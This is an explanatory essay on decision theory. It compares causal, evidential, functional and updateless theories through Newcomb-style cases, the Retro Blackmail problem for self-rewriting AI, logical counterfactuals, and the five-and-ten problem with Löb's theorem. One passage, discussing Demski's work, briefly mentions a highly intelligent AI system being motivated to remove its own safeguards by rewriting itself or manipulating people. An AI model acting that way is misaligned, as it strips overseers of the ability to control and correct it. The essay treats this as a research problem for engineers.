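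A proposal posted online in July 2026 divides the subject in a similar way but calls MIRI's part "commitment theory". It starts from the uncontroversial point that someone who expects a near-perfect predictor to consider blackmailing her should commit in advance to not paying, if she can. The proposal generalises this into a single commitment, made as early as possible, to do whatever it would have been good to have committed to. Someone who kept it would refuse to pay blackmailers, pay the driver who rescued her, and even take the box with the visible bomb. She wouldn't have to claim that these acts were rational or that she could change the past.

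The proposal claims to give the same practical advice as FDT and to improve on Global CDT in cases that nobody foresaw, such as a bet on a distant digit of π. Once a Global CDT agent knows the digit, it knows the other outcome was never possible, so it sees no benefit in being disposed to pay after losing. Someone who has made the general commitment can still ask what she would have agreed to before she knew. But to work out which commitments would have been good, she needs a theory of counterfactuals, which the proposal leaves open. Its author doesn't prefer this framing and thinks it fails because nobody can avoid the metaphysical questions.

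Philosophers have already written about such commitments, which they call "binding". In *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, Schwarz says that an agent who has bound herself is like an automaton. When the boxes appear, she takes only one, but she is carrying out an earlier plan rather than making a decision. Schwarz accepts, at least for the sake of argument, that an ideally rational agent would bind herself if she knew about the problem before the prediction. He doubts the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn's recommendation that people bind themselves in case they ever face such a problem.

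His reason is a case called Newcomb's Revenge. A demon finds out whether the agent would take one box or both in the ordinary Newcomb's problem. If she would take one, the demon leaves the opaque box empty, and if she would take both, the demon puts $1,000,000 in it. Everyone takes both boxes in Newcomb's Revenge itself, so people committed to taking one box in the ordinary problem get $1,000, and people who would take both get $1,001,000.

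Suppose someone will face one of these two problems, each with probability one half, and the predictor and the demon never make mistakes. The average payoffs are:

Committed to one box in the ordinary problem: ($1,000,000 + $1,000) / 2 = $500,500

Disposed to take both: ($1,000 + $1,001,000) / 2 = $501,000

The commitment is worth making only if the ordinary problem is at least slightly more likely than the revenge version. One of Schwarz's readers replied that people face something like the ordinary problem whenever others decide whether to trust them, while vengeful demons are rare. This is plausible, but it is a claim about the world, so whether the general commitment matches FDT's advice depends on how common such demons are. If they were common, the good commitment would be to take both boxes in the ordinary problem, which is not what FDT usually recommends.

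### An agent that rewrites itself

Self-endorsement might connect the two questions. A criterion of rightness applies to every act, including adopting a decision procedure, so one can ask whether R_CDT recommends running P_CDT. For an AI system that can rewrite its own code, this is a practical question. The test also seems to avoid the circularity in MIRI's request, because it judges each theory by its own counterfactuals and doesn't need an independent standard for the best action.

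CDT fails the test when the program plays a Prisoner's Dilemma against its own copy. If the program can rewrite itself before the copying, it makes itself cooperate, and each player gets 2. If it can rewrite itself only after the copying, it leaves itself unchanged, and each gets 1.

Soares and Fallenstein call a theory like this "unstable under reflection". Before the copying, the agent can foresee that it will later treat the other program's behaviour as beyond its control, and it would give something up to prevent this. They say EDT is unstable for similar reasons. In *Causal decision theory is unsatisfactory*, Soares also claims that any sufficiently powerful intelligence built to use CDT would soon rewrite itself to stop using it.

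MIRI's researchers use "son of CDT" for the theory that a CDT agent would adopt if it could rewrite itself. An agent that switches to this theory will always do what would have been best according to the causal counterfactuals at the time of the switch. Arbital's *Son of CDT*, an entry on a reference site that Yudkowsky helped to found, explains what this means for Newcomb's problem. The new agent takes one box if the predictor examined it, but takes both if the predictor examined the old CDT agent and worked out what successor it would write. Any agents that the successor builds will keep the time of the original switch as their cutoff.

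Bensinger considers this cutoff arbitrary. He imagines a woman who adopts son of CDT at 20 and later faces an election in which like-minded people would do better by coordinating their votes. She would coordinate with her friends to the extent that they came to think alike after she turned 20, but she would ignore any similarity that came from growing up together. Garfinkel doubts that she would consider even the later similarities, because changing only herself wouldn't make her friends vote differently. If Garfinkel is right, son of CDT is less arbitrary than Bensinger thinks, but it also leads to less cooperation.

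Others doubt that a CDT agent has one definite successor, because what it would turn itself into depends on the situations it expects to face. If it expected large rewards for always choosing the alphabetically first action, it would become an agent that does so.

### Retro Blackmail

If son of CDT were good enough, engineers could build a CDT agent and let it repair itself. An AI researcher made this argument to Yudkowsky in 2018. The researcher was more than 99% confident that things would go well if people built a superintelligence that followed CDT and had the right goals, partly because he trusted whatever it would turn itself into. Soares and Fallenstein designed their Retro Blackmail problem to show that a CDT agent would turn itself into something inadequate.

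The problem is a variant of the virus case in which the blackmailer, a researcher, already has the AI system's original source code. The system then gets a chance to install a patch that would make it refuse all blackmail. After that, the researcher uses the original code to predict what the system will do, and releases the virus only if confident of being paid. If the virus is released, the system loses $100 million if it pays and $150 million if it refuses, as before. The system knows all of this.

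If the system installs the patch, as Soares and Fallenstein think it should, the researcher can tell from the original code that it would patch itself and refuse to pay. The researcher then never releases the virus, and the system loses nothing.

The researcher's prediction depends on what a modelled system, run from the original code, would do. A CDT agent, by contrast, reasons that it can't causally affect the modelled system, so it assigns a fixed probability s to that system leaving itself unpatched. If the modelled system does leave itself unpatched, the researcher will release the virus whatever the agent does.

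| What the agent supposes about the modelled system | Expected loss with the patch | Expected loss without it |
|---|---|---|
| Its choice stays fixed (CDT) | s × $150 million | s × $100 million |
| It makes the same choice as the real system (UDT, FDT) | $0 | $100 million |

In the first row, the patch can't prevent the blackmail and only stops the system from paying once the virus is out. Going without the patch saves s × $50 million on average. If the system is certain that the modelled system stays unpatched, then s is 1, and it would pay anything less than $50 million to avoid the patch. This is where Soares and Fallenstein's figure of $49 million comes from. If s were one half, it would pay up to $25 million. That certainty may be justified, because the modelled system reasons the same way and also leaves itself unpatched.

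The patch would work against an ordinary blackmailer, who reads the system's code after the system has had a chance to change it. If the blackmailer has the original code, a CDT system never sees a benefit in the patch, because the original code is already fixed. A version of CDT that chooses whole policies refuses to pay an ordinary blackmailer but still pays this one. To refuse, an agent has to suppose that its algorithm gives the same output wherever it runs, which is UDT's other main idea. Son of CDT doesn't suppose this about predictions based on the agent's original code, so it pays too.

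Unlike the system's choice, the engineers' choice affects the researcher's prediction, because they write the original code. By R_CDT, they should therefore build a system that would refuse to pay. Followers of CDT and FDT would disagree about the design only if the researcher's prediction didn't depend on it, for instance because the researcher had predicted the engineers before they started work. According to the commitment theory proposal, humans hardly ever face this problem, because nobody has been predicting them accurately enough. If so, Christiano may be right that people would mostly agree about what to build. The danger comes from building a CDT agent and relying on it to fix its own decision theory.

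In the 2018 discussion, Yudkowsky used the ultimatum game to show how another AI could exploit a CDT agent. One player proposes how to divide $10, and if the other rejects the proposal, neither gets anything. Yudkowsky argued that an agent following logical decision theory could predictably reject any offer below $9.99. A CDT agent would then offer $9.99 and keep one cent. Its successors would do the same, because a CDT agent can't see how building a different successor would change the other player's behaviour. Yudkowsky thought that CDT might be acceptable for a first advanced AI with a narrow task and no freedom to rewrite itself.

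The researcher replied that the first superintelligence could stop any rival from being built. Another participant said that a successor could hide its origins, since the other player can exploit it only by knowing that it descends from a CDT agent. Retro Blackmail rules this out by giving the researcher the original code.

### What does self-endorsement prove?

Bensinger counts CDT's instability as evidence against R_CDT as well as P_CDT. An agent that follows CDT can do well by CDT's own standard only if it can rewrite itself, and it then adopts an awkward rule when simpler ones are available. He asks in what sense it is correct to take two boxes if a better-prepared version of the same person would have taken one.

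Many philosophers are less troubled by this. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz describes it as "standard lore" that people can sometimes be better off irrational. He thinks rational twins will defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma, although irrational twins who cooperated would both do better. Someone who accepts this won't be surprised that CDT can recommend becoming irrational. Similarly, if a billionaire offered $1 million to anyone who sincerely came to believe that the Earth is flat, people would have a good reason to acquire the belief, but it would still be false.

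One weakness of this comparison is that it is unclear what would make a decision irrational apart from its results, whereas the shape of the Earth makes the belief false whatever anyone pays for it. Bensinger pressed Garfinkel on this point, saying he could understand the claim that CDT is more useful than UDT, though he thought it was false, or the claim that people simply value what CDT protects, though he doubted that they value it enough. He could also accept "it just feels right" as a sign that somebody might later find a deeper reason, but not as a sufficient reason in itself.

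Garfinkel relied on a principle he called "Don't Make Things Worse", under which it is not rational to make a decision that will definitely make things worse. UDT violates this principle in the Bomb case. Garfinkel agreed that R_CDT is "self-effacing", meaning it sometimes recommends following another procedure, and he counted this as some evidence against it. But he thought UDT's violation was worse, though he said he could support this judgement only by intuition. He added that many people also consider utilitarianism self-effacing, and few treat that as a decisive objection.

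According to Garfinkel, no criterion can both satisfy his principle and avoid being self-effacing. Another participant compared this to Arrow's theorem, which proves that no ranked voting system can meet a short list of reasonable conditions, and suggested that there may be no single correct criterion. Garfinkel preferred to keep believing that there is a correct criterion and accept that it may be self-effacing. Bensinger would instead give up Garfinkel's principle, because following it as a general policy makes things worse. Self-endorsement can therefore serve as a success criterion only for people who already care more about it than about Garfinkel's principle.

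Passing the test doesn't show that a theory is correct either. Son of CDT passes, since an agent that follows it has no reason to replace it and gives every agent it builds the same cutoff. Yet such an agent gives in to Retro Blackmail, which Soares and Fallenstein regard as a clear mistake. Yudkowsky has acknowledged that decision theory has more than one stable point of this kind.

UDT also passes, but only when judged by the agent's prior. *Two Types of Updatelessness* separates two kinds of case in which an agent can gain by deciding from an earlier point of view. In "all-upside" cases, the agent itself expects to gain at the moment of choice. In "mixed-upside" cases, the gain goes only to other possible versions of the agent, which it no longer believes are real. The bet on a fair coin is a mixed-upside case. An agent that has lost and pays its $1 gets nothing in return, and the benefit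 goes to the version that would have won. Whether paying counts as a gain depends entirely on the prior, and a theory can capture the all-upside gains without the mixed-upside ones. An agent that always judges by its prior will approve of paying, but this gives someone who thinks an agent should judge by what it now knows no reason to pay.

Stability matters to engineers even if it doesn't show which acts are rational. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski starts from the problem that a highly intelligent system might have a motive to remove its own safeguards, by rewriting itself or manipulating people. He studies which properties of an agent persist over time, and sketches results for agents that maximise expected utility, including several versions of UDT. An engineer can insist that safeguards survive self-modification without settling whether to take one box or two in Newcomb's problem. But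 a harmful property can be as stable as a useful one, so the engineer still needs another way to decide which to preserve.

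## What makes a logical counterfactual correct?

UDT and FDT both require an agent to ask what would happen if its algorithm gave an output it doesn't give. An independent account of which answers are correct would supply the standard that MIRI's request lacked. It would also make UDT and FDT definite theories, since at present someone has to judge what the answers are.

### Why the ordinary tools fail

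Some logical counterfactuals seem to make sense. *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) gives the example of P = NP, which says roughly that computers can quickly solve any problem whose solutions they can quickly check. If P = NP, much of the cryptography that protects the internet would fail. Soares and Fallenstein think this conditional would still seem right after a proof that P ≠ NP.

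Classical logic can't explain why one logical counterfactual is correct and another isn't, because in classical logic a false mathematical premise implies everything. Suppose an agent's program provably defects in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and we add the premise that it cooperates. From "it cooperates" we can infer "it cooperates or it wins a billion dollars". But it doesn't cooperate, so it wins a billion dollars. The same steps prove that it wins nothing. Logicians call this the principle of explosion, and it lets us prove any claim about what would happen if the agent took an action it provably doesn't take.

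Probability theory fails differently, because one can't condition on an act the agent is certain not to perform. An agent that hasn't yet worked out its own output temporarily avoids both problems. But its hypothetical cases depend on its ignorance, and it may lose them after a little more calculation.

Physical counterfactuals don't have this problem. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, writes Pearl's method as equations and applies it to the smoking lesion. Each variable has an equation that lists its causes. To find what would happen if a particular smoker didn't smoke, one deletes the equation for smoking, writes "no" wherever smoking appears in the other equations, and recalculates. The lesion stays as it was, since its equation doesn't include smoking. The result describes a possible situation in which something else determined whether the person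 smoked. But an algorithm's output follows from its definition and the rules of arithmetic, so one can't delete an equation and still have the same algorithm.

### A graph with a node for the algorithm

In the causal graph of a Prisoner's Dilemma between copies, no arrow connects the two players' moves. One could try to extend the method with the "logical graph" that Soares and Fallenstein describe, which adds a node for the players' shared algorithm, with arrows to both moves. The agent sets this node to "cooperate" and follows the arrows to calculate the expected utility, then does the same for "defect" and picks the better result. Both moves change together, so the agent compares a utility of 2 for mutual cooperation with 1 for mutual defection, and cooperates.

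This is easy only because whoever drew the graph already knew that the players were copies. A general procedure would have to extract the graph from a description of the world, which requires distinguishing algorithms from the physical processes that run them.

Levinstein and Soares's *Cheating Death in Damascus* defines subjunctive dependence so that it covers exact copies, and presumably a copy translated into another programming language. Recognising a translated copy is harder than recognising an exact one. Computer scientists have proved that no algorithm can tell, for every pair of programs, whether they compute the same function.

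Soares and Fallenstein also consider an opponent that isn't a copy of the agent but makes the same move 80% of the time and the opposite move otherwise. They want a graph in which the opponent's move depends on both the agent's algorithm and a source of randomness. With that graph, cooperating is worth 1.6 on average and defecting 1.4. Without the arrow from the algorithm to the opponent's move, defecting has the higher average payoff, as it does under CDT. The recommendation therefore depends on whether the graph includes that arrow, and nobody has a rule for when to draw it.

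Even with all the nodes in place, a decision theory still needs a rule for how a change in one affects the others. An opponent built to imitate the agent clearly changes when the agent's algorithm does. It is much less clear what happens to an opponent that acts on a rough model of the agent, or whose algorithm correlates with the agent's without referring to it. In *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) considers two successive versions of the same AI model, which are different mathematical functions. He asks whether, if one had, impossibly, given a different output, the other would have done so too. He thinks that no fact could settle this, and that FDT needs such a fact in nearly every case.

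### Too many impossible worlds

Yudkowsky and Soares compare a decision function with a different output to a world where 6288 + 1048 is not 7336. *Contaminated Worlds Theory*, an online essay, shows that this description is ambiguous by listing five readings. Taken literally, the claim implies that 0 ≠ 0, so no number equals itself. Addition might instead work normally except for this one pair of numbers. The plus sign might stand for some other operation, the numeral "1048" might name a different number, or the two sides of the equation might use different number bases. Similarly, if FDT recommended taking both boxes, it might be a different procedure throughout, or the same procedure with one exception.

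The essay also suggests a solution, though its author expects it probably won't work. If FDT in fact recommends one-boxing, then supposing that it recommends two-boxing leads to contradictions, while supposing that it recommends one-boxing doesn't. Discarding the "contaminated" worlds, if someone could find them, would leave FDT's actual recommendation. But the same filter would pick out the actual output of any deterministic program, even one that always takes the worst available action. It therefore doesn't show what a program ought to do, which is what MIRI wanted to know.

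Philosophers have studied conditionals with impossible premises, or counterpossibles, for reasons of their own. Huang and Wen (2026), in *Stratified Counterpossible Logic*, begin with a standard pair of examples about Thomas Hobbes, who believed he had squared the circle, a construction that is mathematically impossible:

- If Hobbes had squared the circle, sick children in Afghanistan would have been cured.
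- If Hobbes had squared the circle, we would have been surprised.

Most people would call only the second one true. In the standard theory of Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis, a counterfactual is true if its conclusion holds in the closest possible worlds where its premise holds. No possible world contains a squared circle, so nothing can make either sentence false, and both count as true. Timothy Williamson defends this position, known as vacuism, because it preserves a strong logic. He may be right about English, but vacuism doesn't help an agent choose, because it makes both "if I cooperated, I would get $2" and "if I cooperated, I would get nothing" true whenever the agent's algorithm defects.

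Opponents of vacuism hold that some counterpossibles are false. Daniel Nolan allows for this by adding impossible worlds to the theory. He makes every possible world closer to the actual one than any impossible world is, so that ordinary counterfactuals keep their usual logic. Huang and Wen also separate impossible worlds that violate only the essential nature of things from "anti-logical" worlds, which may contain contradictions. They do this because we can use ordinary logic to reason about some impossibilities. For example, gold necessarily has atomic number 79, but we can sensibly say that gold with atomic number 50 would still be a metal.

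In their system, a selection function picks out the relevant worlds for each premise, and a conditional is true if its conclusion holds in all of them. They prove that the rules of the system yield exactly the valid formulas and that an algorithm can check validity. This is progress on the logic, but a decision theorist also needs to know which counterfactuals are correct, and the rules leave that largely open. In an anti-logical world, each sentence gets its truth value separately, so a sentence can be true there while its obvious consequences are false. The selection function is also almost unconstrained when the premise is logically impossible. As a result, "if my algorithm cooperated, my copy would cooperate" is true in some models that obey the rules and false in others.

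Relevance logics leave a similar gap. They block explosion by requiring a real connection between premises and conclusion, so an agent that uses one no longer has to infer everything from a false premise. *Counterfactual Conditionals in Quantified Modal Logic* (2017) describes versions that handle counterfactuals using possible worlds, but the agent still has to know which worlds to consider.

### Three worries about supposing the impossible

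Schwarz wrote in *On Functional Decision Theory* that he knows of no good model for supposing an impossible proposition. He points out that mathematicians prove there is no largest prime by supposing that there is one and deriving a contradiction. In such proofs, they accept "if A were the case, B would be the case" whenever B follows from A, even if B is absurd. If FDT's suppositions work like this, FDT fails, because if it had recommended taking both boxes, the opaque box would have been empty, and would have contained a million dollars, and would have contained a round square. The P = NP example suggests that people can also reason from impossible premises more selectively, but a defender of FDT would still have to explain how the selection works.

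The incoherence Schwarz raised against using Joyce's theorem is a problem for FDT even without the theorem. If the agent avoids it by giving up the axioms of arithmetic, it can no longer calculate its payoffs. One possible reply is to require less coherence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, some versions of the probability axioms require certainty about all logical truths or even all necessary truths, while others require it only for the truths of propositional logic, the logic of "and", "or" and "not". Under the weakest version, an agent can be certain of the axioms of arithmetic and still doubt a theorem whose proof needs more than propositional logic. This permits impossible suppositions, but it permits a great many of them and gives no reason to prefer one to another.

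Schwarz also asks what the agent should hold fixed. An ordinary supposition concerns an event at a particular time and place, such as someone striking a match. An FDT agent instead supposes that FDT recommends a certain act to anyone who faces a certain kind of problem. The question is whether FDT's recommendations in other problems stay the same under this supposition. If they don't, FDT might recommend giving up $1,000 in one problem because a theory that recommended this would also recommend something profitable in an unrelated one.

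He wonders why FDT needs an impossible supposition. He suggests that the agent could instead suppose it is the kind of agent who chooses A in this problem, which is true of some possible agents even if not of this one. This attractive suggestion removes the mathematical difficulty but not the difficulty about copies. For a program, being a different kind of agent means running different code, and the supposition has to specify whether the copy in the next room runs that code too.

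### The two calculators

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill objects that there may be no facts for an account of logical counterfactuals to capture. He imagines a foreign calculator that is identical to an ordinary one except that it shows a minus sign exactly when the ordinary one doesn't. The foreign calculator might work out the sum and then report its negative, in which case the two calculators run different algorithms. Or people in that country might write positive numbers with a minus sign, in which case the two calculators run the same algorithm and only the notation differs. MacAskill thinks there are just two physical processes, and that which algorithm each one runs depends on how we choose to read its display.

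If so, whether a predictor is running the agent's algorithm also depends on an arbitrary choice of interpretation, and so does whether FDT recommends taking one box or two. The problem is worse under permissive theories of computation, which allow one physical process to run many algorithms at once. Some part of the US economy might happen to match the agent's decision algorithm under a suitable interpretation, and the agent would then have to suppose that the economy changes along with its choice.

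MacAskill adds that most ways of predicting people don't involve running their algorithm. If Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take two, a predictor could do better than chance by asking where someone comes from. FDT would naturally treat this as only a correlation and recommend taking both boxes. One could reply that the prediction depends on the decision in some broader sense, but nobody can check this without an account of the dependence. In MacAskill's view, until there is such an account, FDT is not a new theory "so much as a promissory note".

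Correlation and prediction also lie on a continuum. A gene might influence both what people choose and what is in the box. Now suppose someone looks at the gene before filling the box. Suppose next that this person understands a little of what the gene does, and then a lot. At some point, FDT has to switch from taking two boxes to taking one, and MacAskill finds it implausible that a tiny physical change could make that difference.

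### Does everyone have this problem?

In a comment on the critique, Demski replied that this indeterminacy affects other decision theories too, and that FDT was an attempt to address it directly. EDT has serious trouble with programs that can prove things about their own actions, and CDT still requires someone to decide which part of a computer is "the action".

Defenders of CDT say they never have to suppose anything impossible, because they imagine the agent's decision function changing along with its act. Bentham's Bulldog extends this reply to a deterministic world, where the past and the laws of nature together fix what the agent does. In his view, a causal decision theorist never has to imagine that the past determines one act while the agent performs another. But then something about the past or the laws must differ in the imagined case, and the causal decision theorist has to say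 what differs while keeping the prediction the same.

Demski's reply is therefore partly right, because anyone advising a program needs some account of what varies with its action. But CDT can make do with possible situations and a well-tested method for working out effects, and FDT has no comparable method. Other theories are also incomplete, which is a good reason to study the problem but doesn't help FDT answer the question about the calculators.

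*Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory*, a proposal from July 2026, tries to do without logical counterfactuals. It treats two processes as equivalent if relabelling the inputs and outputs of one gives the other. The two calculators are therefore equivalent, whatever their makers intended, because adding or removing the minus sign turns one's output into the other's. The agent starts from what CDT recommends. It then looks for parts of the world that are probably equivalent to its own decision process, and departs from CDT only if acting on such an equivalence raises its expected utility. This excludes the US economy, because nobody has found an equivalence there that an agent could use.

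Under the proposal, one can check for equivalence by comparing source code, feeding two programs many inputs while trying to make them diverge, or testing a supposed predictor in randomised trials. Its advice changes as predictors become more sophisticated. The agent takes both boxes if the predictor looks only at nationality or a gene, and one box if the predictor simulates it. If the agent can tell whether it is inside the simulation, it takes one box when simulated and both when real. An acknowledged weakness is that the proposal fails against a predictor that rewards the agent for picking its second-best option.

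This is a sensible way to build something, and it answers MacAskill's calculator example about as well as anyone has, but it doesn't resolve the disputed step. Suppose two engineers independently write programs that agree on every input tested. The tests show that the outputs match, but not that one program's output would have been different if the other's had been. Editing one program would leave the other unchanged, so a causal decision theorist can accept every test result and still treat the other program's output as fixed.

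### What could play the part of an experiment?

Even physical counterfactuals can't be observed directly, because nobody can watch the same person both smoke and not smoke. Experiments still provide a partial check. If researchers randomly assign people to two groups, the difference between the groups' averages estimates the treatment's average effect. Counterfactuals must also satisfy a condition that Sjölander calls "consistency". If a person actually smokes, what would happen if she smoked must be what does happen. A theory that gets this wrong about an observed case is mistaken.

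Consistency also applies to algorithms, since supposing that a program gives its actual output should change nothing. But it doesn't determine what would happen if the program gave a different output. Running the program again can't test this, because the same input produces the same output. An engineer can edit the program to make it cooperate and see how a predictor reacts. This is a valid test of how the predictor responds to different code, but the logical counterfactual concerns the unedited code, and often a prediction that somebody made before the edit.

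Demski gives an example of how long a disagreement can last under these conditions. An agent repeatedly faces a small version of Newcomb's problem. One box holds $1, and the other holds $10 if a perfect predictor expects the agent to take only that box. One hypothesis is that the contents are fixed, and the other is that they depend on the agent's choice. Suppose the agent takes only the second box and finds $10.

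| Hypothesis | If it takes one box | If it had taken both |
|---|---|---|
| Contents stay fixed | $10 | $11 |
| Contents follow the choice | $10 | $1 |

Both hypotheses fit what happened. If the agent takes both boxes next time and gets $1, the result still fits the first hypothesis, on which the $10 wasn't there on that occasion. The hypotheses differ only about the option not taken, so the agent could go on believing forever that, when it took one box, taking both would have yielded $11.

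### A bet against one's own counterfactuals

Demski has also proposed a test that compares two expectations an agent has for each action, so it doesn't require observing the untaken option. The conditional expectation is what the agent expects to get given that it turns out to take the action. The counterfactual expectation is what it thinks it would get if it took the action. In 2020, Demski argued that if the two differ, a bookmaker can offer the agent a set of bets (a Dutch book) that it will accept and that is certain to lose it money. The argument applies to both causal and logical counterfactuals.

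In a simple example, an agent that reasons by causal counterfactuals plays the Prisoner's Dilemma against its copy for dollars. Before choosing, it thinks there is a 50% chance that it will cooperate, and so a 50% chance that its copy will.

1. The bookmaker offers a ticket for 40 cents. The ticket is void if the agent defects. If the agent cooperates, the ticket pays it $1 if the copy cooperates and costs it $1 if the copy defects. Given that the agent cooperates, the copy certainly does too, so the ticket is worth 0.5 × $1, or 50 cents. The agent buys it.
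2. While the agent is choosing, the bookmaker offers to buy the ticket back for 20 cents. The agent now holds the copy's chance of cooperating at 50% whatever it does itself. If it cooperated, the ticket would be worth 0.5 × $1 − 0.5 × $1, which is nothing. If it defected, the ticket would be void. So it sells.

The agent has lost 20 cents on the ticket whichever move it makes, and the bookmaker knew nothing that the agent didn't. An agent that supposes both copies change together would value the ticket at $1 if it cooperated, so it would refuse to sell the ticket for 20 cents while cooperating.

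Under this test, any graph we draw for the opponent that matches the agent 80% of the time should give cooperating a value of 1.6, because that is what the agent expects given that it cooperates. We can apply the test without deciding whether two processes run the same algorithm.

But the test is also a problem for FDT. In the smoking lesion problem as philosophers usually describe it, an agent that is unsure whether it will smoke expects worse health given that it smokes, while FDT counts its health as the same either way. The same bookmaker could therefore take money from an FDT agent. Bentham's Bulldog argues that if FDT's defenders replace logical counterfactuals with ordinary conditional expectations, they get an updateless version of EDT, which gives the advice about smoking that they wanted to avoid. They could use the tickle defence and say that an agent who knows her own motives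 sees no remaining correlation between smoking and bad health. Demski makes a similar argument about prediction. If the agent knows at least as much about its coming choice as a fallible predictor does, it learns nothing more from the prediction. EDT then takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem, and anyone who accepts the test has to accept that result too.

A defender of CDT can also question the argument's assumptions, mainly that the agent gives the action some positive probability just before it chooses. An agent that already knows it will defect would pay nothing for the ticket. In that case, the argument shows only that the two expectations must agree about the action the agent takes, which is the consistency condition again. Demski thinks that realistic agents are rarely certain of what they will do, since they can't fully predict their own calculations. But one critic pointed out that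 if the agent is unsure only because it sometimes acts at random, the ticket gets its value from those random occasions, and selling it when the agent acts deliberately need not be a mistake.

Demski also assumes that the bets are too small to affect what the agent does, and that buying the ticket doesn't change the chances of anything else. These assumptions are normal for an argument of this kind, but they are more questionable here because the bets are about the agent's own choice.

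Demski doesn't conclude that everyone should adopt EDT, because an agent that calculates its counterfactuals directly from conditional probabilities goes wrong in Troll Bridge, a problem about agents that reason by proof. He prefers counterfactuals that come to match the conditional expectations in real situations without being calculated from them. He compares this to probability theory, which made progress by asking what makes a set of beliefs coherent and leaving open which beliefs are correct. On this view, many different logical counterfactuals could be acceptable, and the task is to find the constraints on them. Demski had not constructed such a theory when he proposed this. He expected that even a complete one would leave Parfit's hitchhiker and the transparent boxes unsolved, because those cases also depend on whether an agent should choose from its prior.

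## What does the five-and-ten problem test?

In the five-and-ten problem, a $5 bill and a $10 bill lie on a table, and an agent that cares only about money may take one. It should take the $10. Followers of CDT, EDT and FDT all agree, because nobody in the story predicts or copies the agent. This agreement makes the problem unusual in decision theory, since a proposal that takes the $5 fails by everyone's standards. Yet some reasonable-looking programs take the $5, and more computing time doesn't help them.

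LessWrong's wiki entry *5 and 10* gives an informal version. Someone choosing between $5 and $10 knows that she always maximises money, and supposes that she takes the $5. She reasons that since she always takes the larger sum, $5 must be more than $10, so she should take it. No human would be convinced, but a program that reasons by formal proof can go wrong in a similar way.

### How a valid proof leads to the wrong bill

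Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, a survey of the difficulties facing agents that are part of their own environment, set the problem out as two short programs. The universe program pays the agent the value of whichever bill it takes. The agent program knows the source code of both programs. It spends a long time looking for proofs of sentences of this form, where x and y can each be 0, 5 or 10:

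If the agent takes the $5 it gets x, and if the agent takes the $10 it gets y.

If the agent finds a proof of such a sentence with x greater than y, it takes the $5; otherwise it takes the $10. The proofs are in a formal theory such as Peano Arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers, which can also describe what programs do. The design looks safe because the agent takes the $5 only if it finds a valid proof that the $5 is better.

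Let P be the sentence "if the agent takes the $5 it gets $5, and if the agent takes the $10 it gets $0". Here "if" has its meaning from classical logic, where any conditional with a false premise is true.

1. Suppose P has a proof. The agent finds it and takes the $5.
2. The universe pays $5, so what P claims about taking the $5 is true.
3. The agent doesn't take the $10, so what P claims about taking the $10 has a false premise and is true as well.
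4. So if P is provable, P is true. This follows from the source code of the two programs, so the agent's theory can prove it.
5. By Löb's theorem, the theory therefore proves P.
6. The agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

The surprising step is Löb's theorem, which Martin Löb proved in 1955, according to an article in Inference. By this theorem, a theory that can prove "if P is provable, then P" can also prove P. So a consistent theory can't prove that conditional for every sentence, even though doing so would amount to trusting its own proofs. For example, if Peano Arithmetic could prove "if 0 = 1 is provable, then 0 = 1", it could also prove that 0 = 1.

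The proof of the theorem uses a sentence S that is equivalent to "if S is provable, then P". Suppose S is provable. The theory can check that proof, so it also proves that S is provable. Together with S, this gives a proof of P. We assume that if P is provable then P is true, so P is true. This shows that if S is provable, then P. That statement is equivalent to S, so S is provable, and P follows.

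Demski and Garrabrant call the agent's proof "spurious", although it contains no logical mistake. The agent rejects the $10 because it can prove that taking it would yield nothing, and it can prove this only because it doesn't take the $10. Thinking longer leads to the same proof, and since the agent never takes the $10, it never finds out what it would have received.

### Does the failure depend on an odd design?

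The derivation assumes that the agent searches long enough to find the spurious proof. Löb's original theorem puts no limit on the length of proofs, but Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, proved a version for reasoners with limited memory and processing speed. A limit on the search therefore protects the agent only if it is too short for the agent to find the spurious proof.

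Demski and Garrabrant admit that they "slightly cheated" in another way. Their agent needs a proof to take the $5 but takes the $10 by default, and this asymmetry is why the same argument doesn't lead it to the $10. The online post *Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem* objects that the derivation seems to work only if the agent is hard-coded to look for one arbitrary statement, and such an agent would hardly be maximising anything.

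The complaint is fair for the toy program, but the problem also affects a more natural one. Suppose an agent looks for any proof that assigns a payoff to each bill, trying short proofs first, and then takes the better bill. In the simple universe it takes the $10, because a very short proof shows that each bill pays its face value. But if the universe runs a long calculation before it pays out the $10, a spurious proof may be shorter than a genuine one, because a genuine proof has to work through the calculation and a spurious one can skip it. Vladimir Slepnev, the programmer behind the number game that UDT plays badly, pointed this out in *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (2012). He added that if the long calculation ended in a payoff of 0 instead, the agent might take the right action because of a spurious proof. An agent can therefore pass the test in one universe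 with reasoning that would fail in another.

The agent also has to know something about the order of its own search. *UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014) studies agents that check each action's possible payoffs in a fixed order and record the first one they can prove. Suppose such an agent tries $0 before $10 for the $10 bill, and tries $5 first for the $5 bill. If its theory proved that it doesn't take the $10, the theory would also prove that taking the $10 yields $0, since a false premise implies anything. The agent would then record $0 for the $10 bill and take the $5. So a proof that it doesn't take the $10 would make that true, and Löb's theorem again supplies the proof. The agent can reason this way only if it knows it would find the $0 proof first. Benson-Tilsen concludes that this kind of self-knowledge seems dangerous.

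### Where the problem came from

The problem grew out of an attempt to explain how a deterministic program can have options. In *What a reduction of "could" could look like* (2010), Slepnev described a program that has its own source code and its world's. It looks for proofs, up to a fixed length, that a given action implies a given payoff, then takes the action with the highest proven payoff. In Newcomb's problem, it can easily prove that taking one box implies $1,000,000 and that taking both implies $1,000, so it takes one. It compares both actions even though only one is consistent with its code.

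A commenter noticed that true conditionals can still mislead such a program. Suppose action 1 pays 1,000 and action 2 pays 5, and the agent relies on a module that assigns probabilities to logical statements. The module assigns 99% probability to "action 1 implies a payoff of 1" and to "action 2 implies a payoff of 5". The agent therefore takes action 2 and gets 5. Both conditionals are then true, the first only because the agent didn't take action 1.

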